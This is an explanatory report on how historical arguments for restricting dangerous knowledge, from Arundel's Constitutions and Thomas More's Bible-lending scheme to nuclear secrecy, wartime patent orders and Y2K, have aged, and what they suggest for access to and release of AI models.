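# Historical arguments for restricting dangerous knowledge and how they aged

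## What restricting dangerous knowledge means

For about five centuries, churches, governments and scientists have argued that some knowledge and tools are too dangerous to be available to everyone. They have said this about the Bible in everyday language, the printing press, nuclear physics, strong cryptography, experiments that make viruses spread more easily and, recently, AI models. Here, a restriction means any rule or practice that keeps some people from knowledge or a tool.

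Restricting dangerous knowledge can mean very different things. In the 1980s, Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of the retired British intelligence officer Peter Wright. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) calls it a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the attempted ban. Governments also guard physical materials such as highly enriched uranium, the explosive material in one type of atomic bomb. *Removing Knowledge* (Galison, 2004) puts its cost in the 1950s at about $25,000 a kilogram, compared with roughly $40 for ordinary uranium metal. American officials kept even the price secret until 1955, presumably because it would reveal something about how the uranium was produced.

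Anyone with a copy of *Spycatcher* could lend or photocopy it, and the ban drew attention to it. A spy who learned the price of enriched uranium, or all the physics of enriching it, would still have had no uranium. An argument for restricting uranium may therefore fail for a book, so it helps to ask what a restriction withholds, how, and from whom.

### Ideas, recipes, tools and materials

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He separates detailed data, such as the full genome of a deadly virus or the design drawings of a thermonuclear weapon, from general ideas, such as the thought that a fission reaction could power a bomb. A general idea can be more valuable than the data, because a well-prepared team may need only the idea to work out the details. Sometimes showing that something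 is possible is enough to start others working on it. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard. An adversary faces a vast number of possible ways to do harm, and public worry about one of them narrows the search, even when all the relevant facts are already published.

A court had to sort out these layers in 1979, when the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the federal judge, Warren (1979), found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb's operation that he could not find in public sources. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, because building the weapon also took a large, sophisticated industry and resourceful scientists and technicians. But he thought the concepts might let a medium-sized nation avoid some unproductive lines of research. To show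 how much one idea can matter, he gave the example of French physicists working on the chain reaction in the late 1930s. They failed to take full account of the fact that neutrons from one fission cause further fissions, and no nuclear physicist noticed the error for about a year.

Such a concept may not stay secret for long. Galison describes how American classifiers distinguish "subjective" secrets, such as the hour of a parachute drop, from "objective" ones, such as the number of neutrons that a uranium nucleus emits when it splits. Someone chooses the hour of the drop, and it loses its value once the troops have landed. The neutron count is a fact of nature that stays useful indefinitely, and any laboratory with enough effort and equipment can measure it. Independent rediscovery, in which outsiders find the restricted knowledge for themselves without a leak, is therefore always possible.

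Tools and materials differ from knowledge because somebody has to make and deliver them. One that is scarce and hard to replace is a chokepoint, something a person needs in addition to the knowledge and that an authority can control. Enriched uranium is the standard example. Software is an awkward case because it functions as a tool but can be copied as easily as a text.

Most of what authorities want to control also has innocent uses, which is usually called dual use. In European export law, as summarised by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the term covers items, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. The control list ranges from nuclear materials to computers, lasers and marine equipment. American biosecurity policy has used the term more broadly. The *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, from ASPR, the federal office for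 health emergencies, cites a 2012 definition covering life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. This report uses dual use in the broad sense of usable for both benefit and serious harm. John Stuart Mill described the problem in *On Liberty* (1859), using poison as his example. He reasons that a ban would be right if people bought poisons only to commit murder, but they also buy them for useful purposes, and any rule that burdens the murderer also burdens the other customers.

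### Bans, licences and other means

A ban forbids an activity outright, and a licensing rule forbids it until an official approves. Secrecy acts earlier, by keeping the knowledge from circulating. In most of the American system, an official has to decide that a document is secret. Galison counts 4,132 people with that authority in 2001 and 260,678 original decisions that year. Some 32.8 million further classifications followed as later documents drew on the secret ones. Nuclear weapons knowledge needs no such decision, because the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 make it "born secret". If a private person without a security clearance thinks of a new bomb mechanism and writes it down, they are, strictly speaking, not allowed to possess the page.

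Export controls leave something legal at home but regulate its transfer abroad. An EU exporter seeking a licence must tell the authorities the destination, end user and intended use. A funding pause leaves research legal but temporarily withholds money for it. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) also withholds money, but with no end date. It denies federal funds to experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous, for instance by increasing its transmissibility. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose eligibility for federal life-science funds for up to five years. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping privately funded work would require new legislation.

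With vetted access, the owner of a tool lets approved users work with it through a service that the owner can monitor and withdraw, as Anthropic does with its strongest AI model for cybersecurity and biology. Mill suggested something similar for poisons. He rejected a rule requiring every buyer to bring a doctor's certificate, because it would make poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to obtain for legitimate purposes. He preferred a register in which sellers would record the buyer's name and address, the time, the quantity and the stated purpose. He thought this would barely inconvenience honest buyers but would make it much harder for a poisoner to escape detection.

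Lawyers also divide restrictions by their timing. Prior restraint stops a publication before it appears, rather than punishing its author afterwards. In a passage quoted by First Amendment Watch, the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone defined press liberty as "laying no previous restraints upon publications", though a writer could still be punished for printing something criminal. American courts inherited the idea and presume strongly against prior restraint. The Free Speech Center's encyclopedia of American free-speech law traces the doctrine to *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law against malicious newspapers by five votes to four. In 1971 the Court let two newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War.

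Warren knew those precedents and stopped Morland's article anyway, although as far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this fashion. He cited a "disparity of risk". A later court or legislature could repair the damage to free speech if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but nobody could undo a nuclear war if he wrongly let it publish and one followed. Punishing an author afterwards is no remedy for harm on that scale. But the same reasoning favours restraint whenever an official can describe a large enough catastrophe, however unlikely, and Warren said little about how likely this one was.

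Meyerson reports in *The Neglected History of the Prior Restraint Doctrine* that many respected commentators now see the timing as a "distinction without a difference", and a publisher who expects prison may indeed keep silent without any censor. But the timing still matters a good deal in court. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, predict that if a law made AI research classified, American courts would treat it as a classic prior restraint, which the government can defend only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think a licensing scheme for releasing AI models would count as an administrative restraint and probably survive.

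### The people kept out

Some restrictions apply to everyone, while others apply only to certain countries, institutions or people. The American policy of July 2026 contains both kinds. It denies federal money to the most dangerous experiments on pathogens, at home and abroad. It also withholds funds from life-science research in "countries of concern", or by listed foreign institutions and individuals, whether or not the experiment is dangerous in itself.

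More often the restrictor wants to keep knowledge from a particular group, such as an enemy. Bostrom points out that a country's own weapons research adds to this hazard, because enemies get the results through spying and imitation until "we battle our own inventions". The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to disclose nuclear weapons data if they have reason to believe that disclosure will injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. But nobody can keep a printed text from the enemy without keeping it from the public too. Warren accepted this because he saw no plausible reason why citizens needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, thought that publication would benefit the country by showing that its security did not depend on secrecy.

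Another group is the untrained, whom the restrictor expects to do harm without meaning to. Rules that only doctors may authorise the purchase of a poison are aimed at this group, as were the old rules that left scripture to the clergy. Foreigners are also a common target, often as a substitute for enemies, because officials can check a passport more easily than an intention. Some of these rules are more selective than others. EU law has standing authorisations for certain exports to ten friendly countries, including Japan and Canada, whereas in June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes that episode as chaotic.

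### False doctrines and working recipes

Bostrom's definition covers only true information, which leaves out a large part of the history. The censor of a heretical book thought it was false and feared that people would believe it. Bostrom makes the same point about a creationist who wants evolution kept out of schools. Such a person believes evolution is false and is not trying to conceal a truth.

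A method for making a virus more transmissible is dangerous because it works. Critics can try to refute a false doctrine, which does harm through people's beliefs, but argument can't make a working method less dangerous. Public scrutiny may only correct the method's mistakes.

The two are not always easy to tell apart. Authorities have called writings seditious because they threatened obedience, which true reports can do as well as false ones. The Pentagon Papers, for example, were genuine documents. The government cited national security when it went to court to stop their publication, but on Warren's reading of the case, it gave the judges no cogent reason to fear more than some embarrassment to officials.

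### The case for openness

The classic defence of open publication comes from Mill and from John Milton, whose *Areopagitica* (1644) attacked the licensing of books. Mill argues that a silenced opinion may be true, and that whoever silences it assumes his own infallibility. He adds that a mistaken opinion may still hold part of the truth. Silencing even a wholly false one does harm, in his view, because people who never hear their beliefs challenged come to hold them as prejudices and eventually forget what they mean.

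Mill took seriously the objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement, so they should also be free to suppress a doctrine they sincerely think harmful. He answered that presuming an opinion true because nobody has managed to refute it is very different from assuming it true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. People correct their errors through discussion and experience, and their confidence in a belief is justified only while others remain free to challenge it.

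This argument concerns opinions, and Mill did not extend it to everything a person might print or sell. He thought a newspaper should be free to call corn dealers starvers of the poor, but that a man who shouts the same words to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house may deserve punishment. He also accepted that governments may act to prevent crimes, though he thought this power far easier to abuse than the power to punish, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. He gives no direct guidance on printed recipes for weapons. His poison example concerns the sale of the substance, and a seller can keep a register of buyers in a way that a publisher of instructions cannot.

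His point about infallibility does apply in one respect. The claim that a piece of knowledge is dangerous is itself an opinion and may be wrong, and when the evidence for it is secret, outsiders cannot contest it. The experts who filed statements in the *Progressive* case disagreed so completely that Warren remarked on how many wise and patriotic people held opposite views.

Mill also limited his principle to adults in societies capable of improving through free discussion, and thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided that it improved them. This exception is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. People who kept difficult books from ordinary readers had made much the same judgement about members of their own society.

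### Five arguments for restriction

Against this general case, advocates of restriction have relied on five arguments. The first is that untrained readers will misunderstand a difficult text and do harm by acting on the mistake. The second is that cheap copying spreads error and sedition faster than anyone can answer them. The third is that an enemy who learns how a weapon works will build it. The fourth is that if a state lets strong encryption spread, it will lose its ability to read other people's messages, which it needs. The fifth is that research meant to prevent a disaster may cause it, for example if an altered virus escapes from the laboratory. The first two arguments are mostly about what people will come to believe. Mill's defence of opinion answers the other three less directly, because they are about what people will be able to do.

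These questions now apply to AI. Anthropic describes its model *Claude Mythos 5.2* as usable "both for good and for harm" and opens it only to vetted organisations. Governments have meanwhile begun to control releases before the rules are settled. Conner (2026) noted in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI ...*, that the American framework was still unpublished. Vagle (2026) noted in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that nobody yet knows whether a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, count as speech.

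## How to judge a restriction afterwards

All five arguments are partly predictions. Someone who wants to keep a bomb design secret is predicting that an enemy would otherwise build the bomb, that secrecy will delay it, and that the benefits of the delay will outweigh the drawbacks of secrecy. An argument for restriction ages well if later evidence supports the predictions it depended on. Some of these predictions can hold up while others fail, so a single verdict on a restriction is often hard to interpret.

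### Four questions

Such a verdict usually runs four questions together:

- Did the feared harm come?
- Did the restriction reduce it?
- What did the restriction cost?
- Was it reasonable on the evidence of the day?

A restriction is vindicated if later events show that it did more good than harm, compared with what would have happened without it. That depends on how much harm the knowledge would have done, how much the restriction reduced that harm, and what benefits were lost. Whether the restriction was justified at the time depends on the evidence that the people who imposed it had or could have had, even if bad luck later made it turn out badly.

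American patent policy in the Second World War shows how much the answers can differ. The patent office ordered more than 11,000 applications kept secret, on subjects from radar to synthetic materials, to keep the inventions from foreign enemies. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the economist Gross traced about three quarters of them through archives and compared them with some 20,000 applications that officials had reviewed and left open. The orders kept the inventions secret. Technical words from the secret applications, such as "radar" and "fission", appeared in print no more than expected until 1945, when officials lifted most of the orders and use of the words jumped.

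The policy also had drawbacks. Firms that had received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Later inventors cited the long-secret patents less often, and Gross suggests that the policy may have wiped out "a full generation of follow-on invention".

Gross measured how far the inventions spread in print. It is much harder to know what Germany or Japan would have done with them, so nobody can say with confidence that the policy prevented the harm officials feared. But officials in 1942 had to decide without knowing this. The enemy could read published patents, and a temporary order was a fairly modest response. The policy kept its secrets, and it was probably justified at the time.

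### A simple model

The following model illustrates how the answers fit together, though nobody could fill in its terms precisely for a real case.

**Net value = (harm per year without the restriction × share prevented × years of head start) + value of defences built meanwhile − (benefit forgone per year × years) − cost of enforcement and abuse**

The head start is the time between a restriction and the moment the restricted thing becomes available anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool would do 100 units of harm a year if everyone had it. A restriction prevents half of that harm, but honest users lose 20 units of benefit a year. Enforcement and abuse do 60 units of harm in total, however long the restriction lasts. The restriction ends when the head start does.

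| Case | Harm prevented | Defences built | Benefit forgone | Enforcement and abuse | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year head start | +500 | 0 | −200 | −60 | +240 |
| Four-month head start | +17 | 0 | −7 | −60 | −50 |
| Four-month head start, used for defence | +17 | +80 | −7 | −60 | +30 |

Only the head start changes between the first two rows, and that turns a large gain into a loss. The restriction gains 30 units for each year it holds, so it needs two years to offset the 60 units lost to enforcement and abuse. In the last row the head start is still four months, but defenders use it to build protections worth 80 units that they would not otherwise have built.

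The number of years can differ between the two brackets. If officials kept the restriction in force for ten years although outsiders had the tool after four months, honest users would keep losing 20 units a year after the restriction had stopped preventing harm, and the net value would fall to about −243. If the yearly benefit forgone exceeded the yearly harm prevented, a longer head start would reduce the net value.

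The difficulty of enforcing a restriction is also easy to underestimate. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute lists what nuclear non-proliferation has required, including an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The essay argues that non-proliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Where there is no such material to control, a restriction may need more intrusive policing and still achieve less.

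### Hindsight and missing evidence

A decade without a catastrophe is very weak evidence either that a restriction worked or that the danger was imaginary. Suppose the 100 units of yearly harm in the example are really a 1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that does 10,000 units of harm. With no restriction, a decade would still pass without a catastrophe about 90 per cent of the time. Halving the risk would raise that to about 95 per cent.

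A restriction is easier to judge when other places faced the same danger and did less about it. The Y2K bug allows such a comparison, although the response to it was repairs rather than restricted knowledge. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, and experts feared that these programs would fail when 2000 arrived. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, cites estimates of A$12 billion spent on repairs in Australia and as much as US$500 billion worldwide. Italy did very little, and its official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, but it had no serious trouble either. Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted.

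Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, compares the spending on Y2K repairs to fire insurance, which nobody calls a waste when the house does not burn down. This fairly defends the decision to spend, but it does not show that the repairs prevented much. Quiggin disputes the decision as well. The consultancy Gartner had forecast that 35 per cent of the failures would come during 1999, but there were no reports of critical systems failing that year, so fixing faults as they appeared should have looked good enough. This is a strong argument against the spending in late 1999 but a weaker one against the spending in 1997, when nobody had this evidence.

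Quiggin also explains why officials had little reason to find out. They would be blamed for any failure if they recommended waiting, but could credit full repairs if nothing went wrong. Australia's official account of its programme was 17 self-congratulatory pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. Officials who restrict knowledge face much the same incentives.

Knowing the outcome also distorts judgements about what people could have foreseen. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) describes an experiment in which students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34 per cent on average. Those told that the British had won put it at 57 per cent. Students given a false ending also rated that ending as more likely, so they were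 not simply recognising the truth. Across four stories, naming an outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they had not been told the outcome, they largely failed to do so.

Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success with 890 participants in 2021 and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. Hindsight bias in general has more support. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that researchers have found it in many experiments and real settings, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect. Helping people reconstruct how things looked beforehand might do more.

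A related bias leads people to judge a decision partly by its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told people everything a decision-maker had known and varied only the outcome. People rated the thinking behind a decision more highly when the result was good. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, found the same effect with 692 participants, including those who had said outcomes should not count.

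Historians have reason to start with documents written before anyone knew the result, by opponents of a restriction as well as its supporters. Warren's opinion in the *Progressive* case is useful because he wrote it in 1979, without knowing, as modern readers do, that no country would use a hydrogen bomb in war in the following decades.

The choice of cases introduces another bias. *Spycatcher* is a famous example of censorship because the ban failed so publicly. A manuscript that a censor quietly destroyed has no readers to complain, and the wartime patent orders are little known even though they kept thousands of inventions out of print. A list of famous restrictions will make restriction look less effective than it was, and may also make it look less harmful, because nobody can list the inventions never made. Gross avoided part of this problem by working from the officials' own files,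 including the applications they did not restrict.

The winners of a dispute tend to write its history. In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, Butterfield (1931) complained that many English historians wrote on the side of Protestants and Whigs, the party associated with Parliament against the Crown, and praised revolutions "provided they have been successful". Their readers had inherited a Bible in English and a fairly free press, so they had good reason to find the old censors foolish. The censors may still have been wrong, but their predictions need to be checked against what happened, including the predictions that came true.

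### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

The value of defences is an especially difficult term in the model, because secrecy can prevent people from building them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing research helps people who want to misuse it more than it helps those who want to stop them. They applied to a single item of knowledge the idea of an "offence-defence balance", which military scholars use for the relative ease of attack and defence.

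Publication helps attackers little if they would have got the knowledge anyway, through independent rediscovery or from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that another research group will soon publish the same result, since every group could make the same excuse. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Publication also helps attackers little if they cannot use what they read, perhaps because using it takes a large investment or other knowledge that the paper leaves out.

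Publishing a result most helps people who are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it, a group in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who benefits also depends on what is published. A new insight helps experts who had almost reached it, ready-made code helps people with less skill, and a trained AI model helps those who could not afford to train one.

Defenders benefit if they learn something new from the publication, enough of them work on the problem, and a good solution exists that they can spread easily. Software flaws often meet these conditions. A company can usually write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet, and attackers have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own. This makes a reasonable case for publishing flaws once the company has had time to fix them.

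Publishing a danger helps defenders less when the remedy is impractical or does not exist. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Some viruses, such as HIV, have no vaccine. Nuclear engineering is a still clearer case, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

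Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argued that AI research is less like the study of software flaws than many AI researchers had assumed. AI often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and people can hardly stop trusting familiar voices. They concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the other benefits of open science, so a paper whose publication would reduce security may still be worth publishing.

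In the model, when attackers rediscover a result, the head start is shorter, and attackers who cannot use the result would have done less harm with it. If publication would have prompted good defences, secrecy loses them, which makes the term for defences negative.

Later work has questioned even the favourable case of software. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time needed to turn a published patch into a working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. The paper models a contest in which an AI company decides when defenders and attackers get a new model. Attackers need only a working exploit, while defenders must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it. In this contest, when both sides got the same stronger model at once, attacks became more frequent and defenders were hardly better off. Defenders gained when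 they had the model first.

Landolt and colleagues calculated that the best head start for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about 168 days, which was better than either immediate release or withholding the model from everyone. That figure is uncertain because they took the two sides' abilities from estimates by a panel of AI-simulated experts, and the best head start was about half as long when they modelled one vulnerability instead of two. The advantage of going first is more robust. It held in at least 80 per cent of their simulations for every pair of models they tried, though it depends on their assumption that defence takes more steps than attack.

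The policy researcher Toner reaches a similar conclusion for AI in general in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, so a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good home computer a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world where a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. She would treat the delay before this happens as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time to secure infrastructure, stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines. She admits the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast.

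Researchers still disagree about whether AI favours attackers or defenders. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that it favours attackers, at least in the short term. But in live hacking contests described in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI attackers and defenders performed nearly equally well, even when the defenders had to keep their services running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology, and warns that AI may increase it.

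Publication also does not guarantee that anyone will work on a defence. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the field rewards papers on attacks too much relative to papers on defences. But *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues from the history of computer security that systems become more robust when outside researchers can study them, and that neglecting those researchers does not make them go away.

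Timing also matters for a reason the simple model leaves out. A company can publish a withheld model next year, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. This is a reason to wait when better evidence is likely to arrive soon, but a much weaker one if nobody is collecting that evidence.

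## Keeping the Bible from untrained readers

The argument that untrained readers will do harm by misunderstanding a difficult text has its longest history in disputes over the Bible. The western Church used a Latin Bible, which most people could not read, so the disputes were about translations into the vernacular, the everyday language of a country. People who wanted to restrict these translations relied on four premises:

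1. Scripture is difficult.
2. Readers without training will misread it.
3. Their mistakes will cost souls, their own and other people's, and will disturb public order.
4. Trained clergy can prevent this by explaining scripture to everyone else.

Almost nobody denied that scripture is difficult. Historical evidence can test the claims about misreading, disorder and the clergy, but not whether a mistaken belief about the sacraments sends anyone to hell. Many supporters of restriction thought damnation was the greatest harm, and anyone who believed that such mistakes led to it would have sacrificed a great deal to prevent them.

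### Laws on who could translate and read

From the 1370s the English theologian John Wycliffe and his followers, the Lollards, translated the whole Bible into English. They also taught that scripture was sufficient without the Church's authority, a view the bishops considered heresy. Thomas Arundel, the archbishop of Canterbury, responded with rules that he drafted in 1407 and issued in 1409. They forbade anyone to translate scripture "by his own authority", or to read a translation made since Wycliffe's time before a bishop or church council had approved it (English text in Marlowe 2012, *Arundel's Constitutions*).

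Arundel's stated concern was with translators rather than readers. He called translation "a dangerous thing" because Saint Jerome, who produced the standard Latin version, had admitted making frequent mistakes. Arundel's other rules required preachers to have a licence, barred schoolmasters from letting their pupils debate the faith, and made the heads of Oxford colleges ask about their members' opinions every month. Owning any part of the new English Bible could now incriminate someone, according to an article from the British Academy. It describes William Harry of Tenterden in Kent, who confessed at his trial in 1428 to reading books of scripture "in the common tongue" and associating with heretics.

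In Germany, Archbishop Berthold von Henneberg of Mainz was more concerned with the readers. In an edict of 1485 against unapproved translations, he asked how uneducated men and women could pick out the true meaning of scripture. He also thought German was too poor a language to express it. New Advent, a Catholic reference site, dates his censorship of the press to 4 January 1486.

The English Parliament passed the most detailed rules about who could read the Bible in 1543. Henry VIII had by then broken with Rome and authorised an English Bible. According to the text in Rhode Island College's *Documents on the changing status of the English Vernacular, 1500-1540*, many of his subjects, especially those "of the lower sorte", had abused the Bible and fallen into erroneous opinions and quarrels. Parliament therefore sorted readers by rank and sex, as extracts in the Alexander S. Lawson Archive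 show.

| Reader | What the Act of 1543 allowed |
|---|---|
| Noblemen and gentlemen with their own households | Reading the Bible to the household, or having a servant read it |
| Merchants with their own households | Reading it privately |
| Noblewomen and gentlewomen | Reading it alone, but not to others |
| Other women, craftsmen, apprentices, journeymen, servants of yeoman rank or below, farmers and labourers | No reading at all |

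These categories poorly match the argument that readers needed training. A gentleman with no training in theology could read the Bible aloud to his whole household, while a studious apprentice was not allowed to read it. Fear of social disorder explains the categories much better, since they excluded the people the government most expected to rebel. Parliament repealed the Act in 1547, after Henry's death.

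The Catholic Church adopted its own general rule in 1564, after the Council of Trent, as part of the Roman Index, its list of forbidden books. Rule IV, printed in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *Council of Trent*, says experience had shown that vernacular Bibles would do "more harm than good" if everyone could have them. A bishop or inquisitor could give written permission to readers he knew would gain in faith and piety. Anyone who kept a Bible without permission could not receive absolution until they handed it over, and a bookseller who supplied one lost the price of the book.

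### Thomas More's lending scheme

Rule IV resembles a proposal that Thomas More made 35 years earlier. More was a lawyer and scholar who became Lord Chancellor of England in 1529. That same year he published *A Dialogue Concerning Heresies* (Thomas More Studies edition, 2023), a long defence of the Church against Luther and his English followers. The book is a conversation between More and a visitor who thinks the clergy are wrong to keep the Bible from laymen.

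Thomas More explained the difficulty of scripture more concretely than Arundel did. In the Psalms and the prophets, the speaker may be the prophet, God, an angel or a devil, and the text can switch between them without warning. More feared that untrained readers would pick exactly these passages to argue about at dinner, "when the wine were in and the wit out", and lead their friends into heresy. He wanted ordinary readers to follow the plain commandments and leave the obscure parts to preachers.

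He nevertheless rejected most of the clergy's reasons for withholding an English Bible. Some clergy called English a vulgar language, but Hebrew, Greek and Latin had also been the ordinary speech of scripture's first readers. To More, banning translations because heretics misused them was like taking away all weapons because of murderers, or cutting off a leg at the knee to keep the toe from gout. He would not keep the Bible from one devout, unlearned layman because of the harm that a hundred heretics would bring on themselves, partly because he blamed the heretics for wilfully abusing the text and did not think other readers should lose it as a result.

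For bishops who still thought general release too risky, More suggested a compromise. The Church would approve a translation, and the bishop would receive every copy and lend them to people he trusted to use them well. Each copy would return to him when the borrower died. If someone abused the book, the bishop could take it away for good or until the reader grew wiser. More compared this to a father who lets a sensible child keep a knife for his meat and takes it from a careless one. He thought a bishop could supply a whole diocese for ten pounds or a little more.

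The bishop could also lend the Bible in parts. He might allow a man the Gospels of Matthew, Mark and Luke but not John, or Paul's letter to the Ephesians but not the much harder one to the Romans. The scheme is an early form of vetted access, which some AI companies now use. It places a fairly light burden on honest readers, and access depends on each reader's conduct rather than rank. More said he would let even the whole Bible circulate in English, and he offered the scheme in case fear of doing so would otherwise keep any of it from circulating.

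The visitor objected that people would resent getting the Bible from a bishop and would rather buy it from a printer. More thought the people a bishop refused would be the most resentful, but he expected bishops to seldom refuse an honest householder. He proposed no appeal for those they did refuse. He also wanted William Tyndale's English New Testament suppressed as heretical, and More's book defends burning people who return to heresy.

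Arundel had provided a way to approve a translation, but in 120 years nobody had used it to publish an English Bible. More thought no printer would pay for an edition when he might lose everything in a dispute over whether the translation predated Wycliffe. He also thought a single bishop would hesitate to approve one without the other bishops. An English reader in 1529 therefore could not get a lawfully printed English Bible, even though the Church had never banned English Bibles outright.

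Rule IV put the principle of individual permission into practice, but bishops soon lost control of it. In a later note on the rule, reproduced by Source Library, Rome told bishops and inquisitors that it was giving them no new power to license vernacular Bibles. The Inquisition's orders and practice had already taken that power away. According to the Church historian François (2014), the Index of 1596 dramatically changed where in Europe Catholics could read the Bible in their own language. More's scheme depended on the bishop's willingness to lend, but Rome could overrule a lenient bishop.

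### Erasmus and Tyndale

Erasmus, the Dutch scholar who published the New Testament in Greek in 1516, was a friend of Thomas More and stayed in the Catholic Church. In a preface to that edition, he urged ordinary people to read scripture. He wanted women to read the Gospels and hoped farmers would sing passages from them at the plough. He accepted that parts of scripture were difficult, but he thought its central teaching was simple and that an honest reader needed piety more than logic. On this view, scholars' disagreements about parts of the book were a poor reason to withhold it from a ploughman.

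Tyndale followed Erasmus's advice and translated the New Testament into English. *The Thomas More / William Tyndale Polemic* (DeCoursey, 2010) traces the long quarrel that followed between him and More. Tyndale thought that the clergy kept services in Latin to mystify the people and charge them for ceremonies they could not understand. He also argued that the danger lay in restricting the Bible, because the Church had mistranslated some of the words on which its authority depended and nobody could discover this without reading the text. The authorities in the Low Countries executed him in 1536.

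More gave his best reply in a later book, where he imagined two ordinary women talking with the reformer Robert Barnes. One trusts Barnes but asks how she will tell truth from error when he has gone. The other cannot read. Neither can spend her life comparing passages. Tyndale wanted to teach people enough to judge for themselves, but this would take years, and in the meantime they would have to trust some preacher.

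More's objection is a good one, but it supports teaching people rather than keeping the book from them, and it leaves open which teachers they should trust. More accepted that if there were real doubt about whether the Church taught the truth, people would need to hear everyone who could argue either side. He thought there was no such doubt, because he believed God guided the Church. Everything else More says about heretical books depends on this assumption of infallibility, which Mill would attack three centuries later.

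### Did untrained readers start the heresies?

Thomas More, who opposed the heretics, wrote that sects had seldom begun among people who knew only their own language and that their leaders were commonly proud men with some learning, although supporters of restriction expected error to come from people who knew too little. Wycliffe had taught at Oxford, Jan Hus in Bohemia was a university master, and Luther was a professor of theology. More concluded that anyone who kept scripture from the unlearned out of fear of heresy would have to keep it from the learned too, and would then have nobody left to trust with it. Arundel's monthly inquiries at Oxford suggest that he had also noticed that heresy often came from educated people.

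Many of the clergy who were supposed to prevent mistakes had little training themselves. Arundel limited ordinary parish priests to a standard syllabus that began with the words "ignorance of priests". In France, Pierre Desrey published commentaries on the Sunday readings in the 1490s for preachers who lacked a thorough education, according to François's *Vernacular Bible Reading in Late Medieval and Early Modern Europe*, a survey of where Catholics could read the Bible before Trent.

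François also describes how the future Pope Pius II visited Bohemia in 1451 and found that simple women among the Taborites, the radical wing of Hus's followers, knew the Bible better than Italian priests did. Opponents of vernacular Bibles later cited these women as a reason for keeping the Bible from lay people. They were at least as worried about lay people who knew enough to argue with a priest as they were about incompetent readers.

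### The Peasants' War and the fear of disorder

The fear of disorder had much better evidence behind it. Luther published his German New Testament in 1522, and in 1524 and 1525 peasants across southern and central Germany rose against their lords. Their best-known list of demands, the Twelve Articles, cited scripture against serfdom. The lords' armies killed tens of thousands of them. Catholic writers had argued that if Luther denied the authority of bishops, all other authority would fall too, and DeCoursey notes that the war greatly strengthened their position.

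Tyndale condemned rebellion, but he was lenient towards people who had only just learned from scripture how badly others had treated them. He argued that Christ's own disciples had once wanted to call down fire on a village, so it was no wonder "if we be not all perfect the first day". He also blamed the Church for filling people's heads with violence against heretics, Turks and Jews. He was in effect predicting that the trouble would pass as readers learned more.

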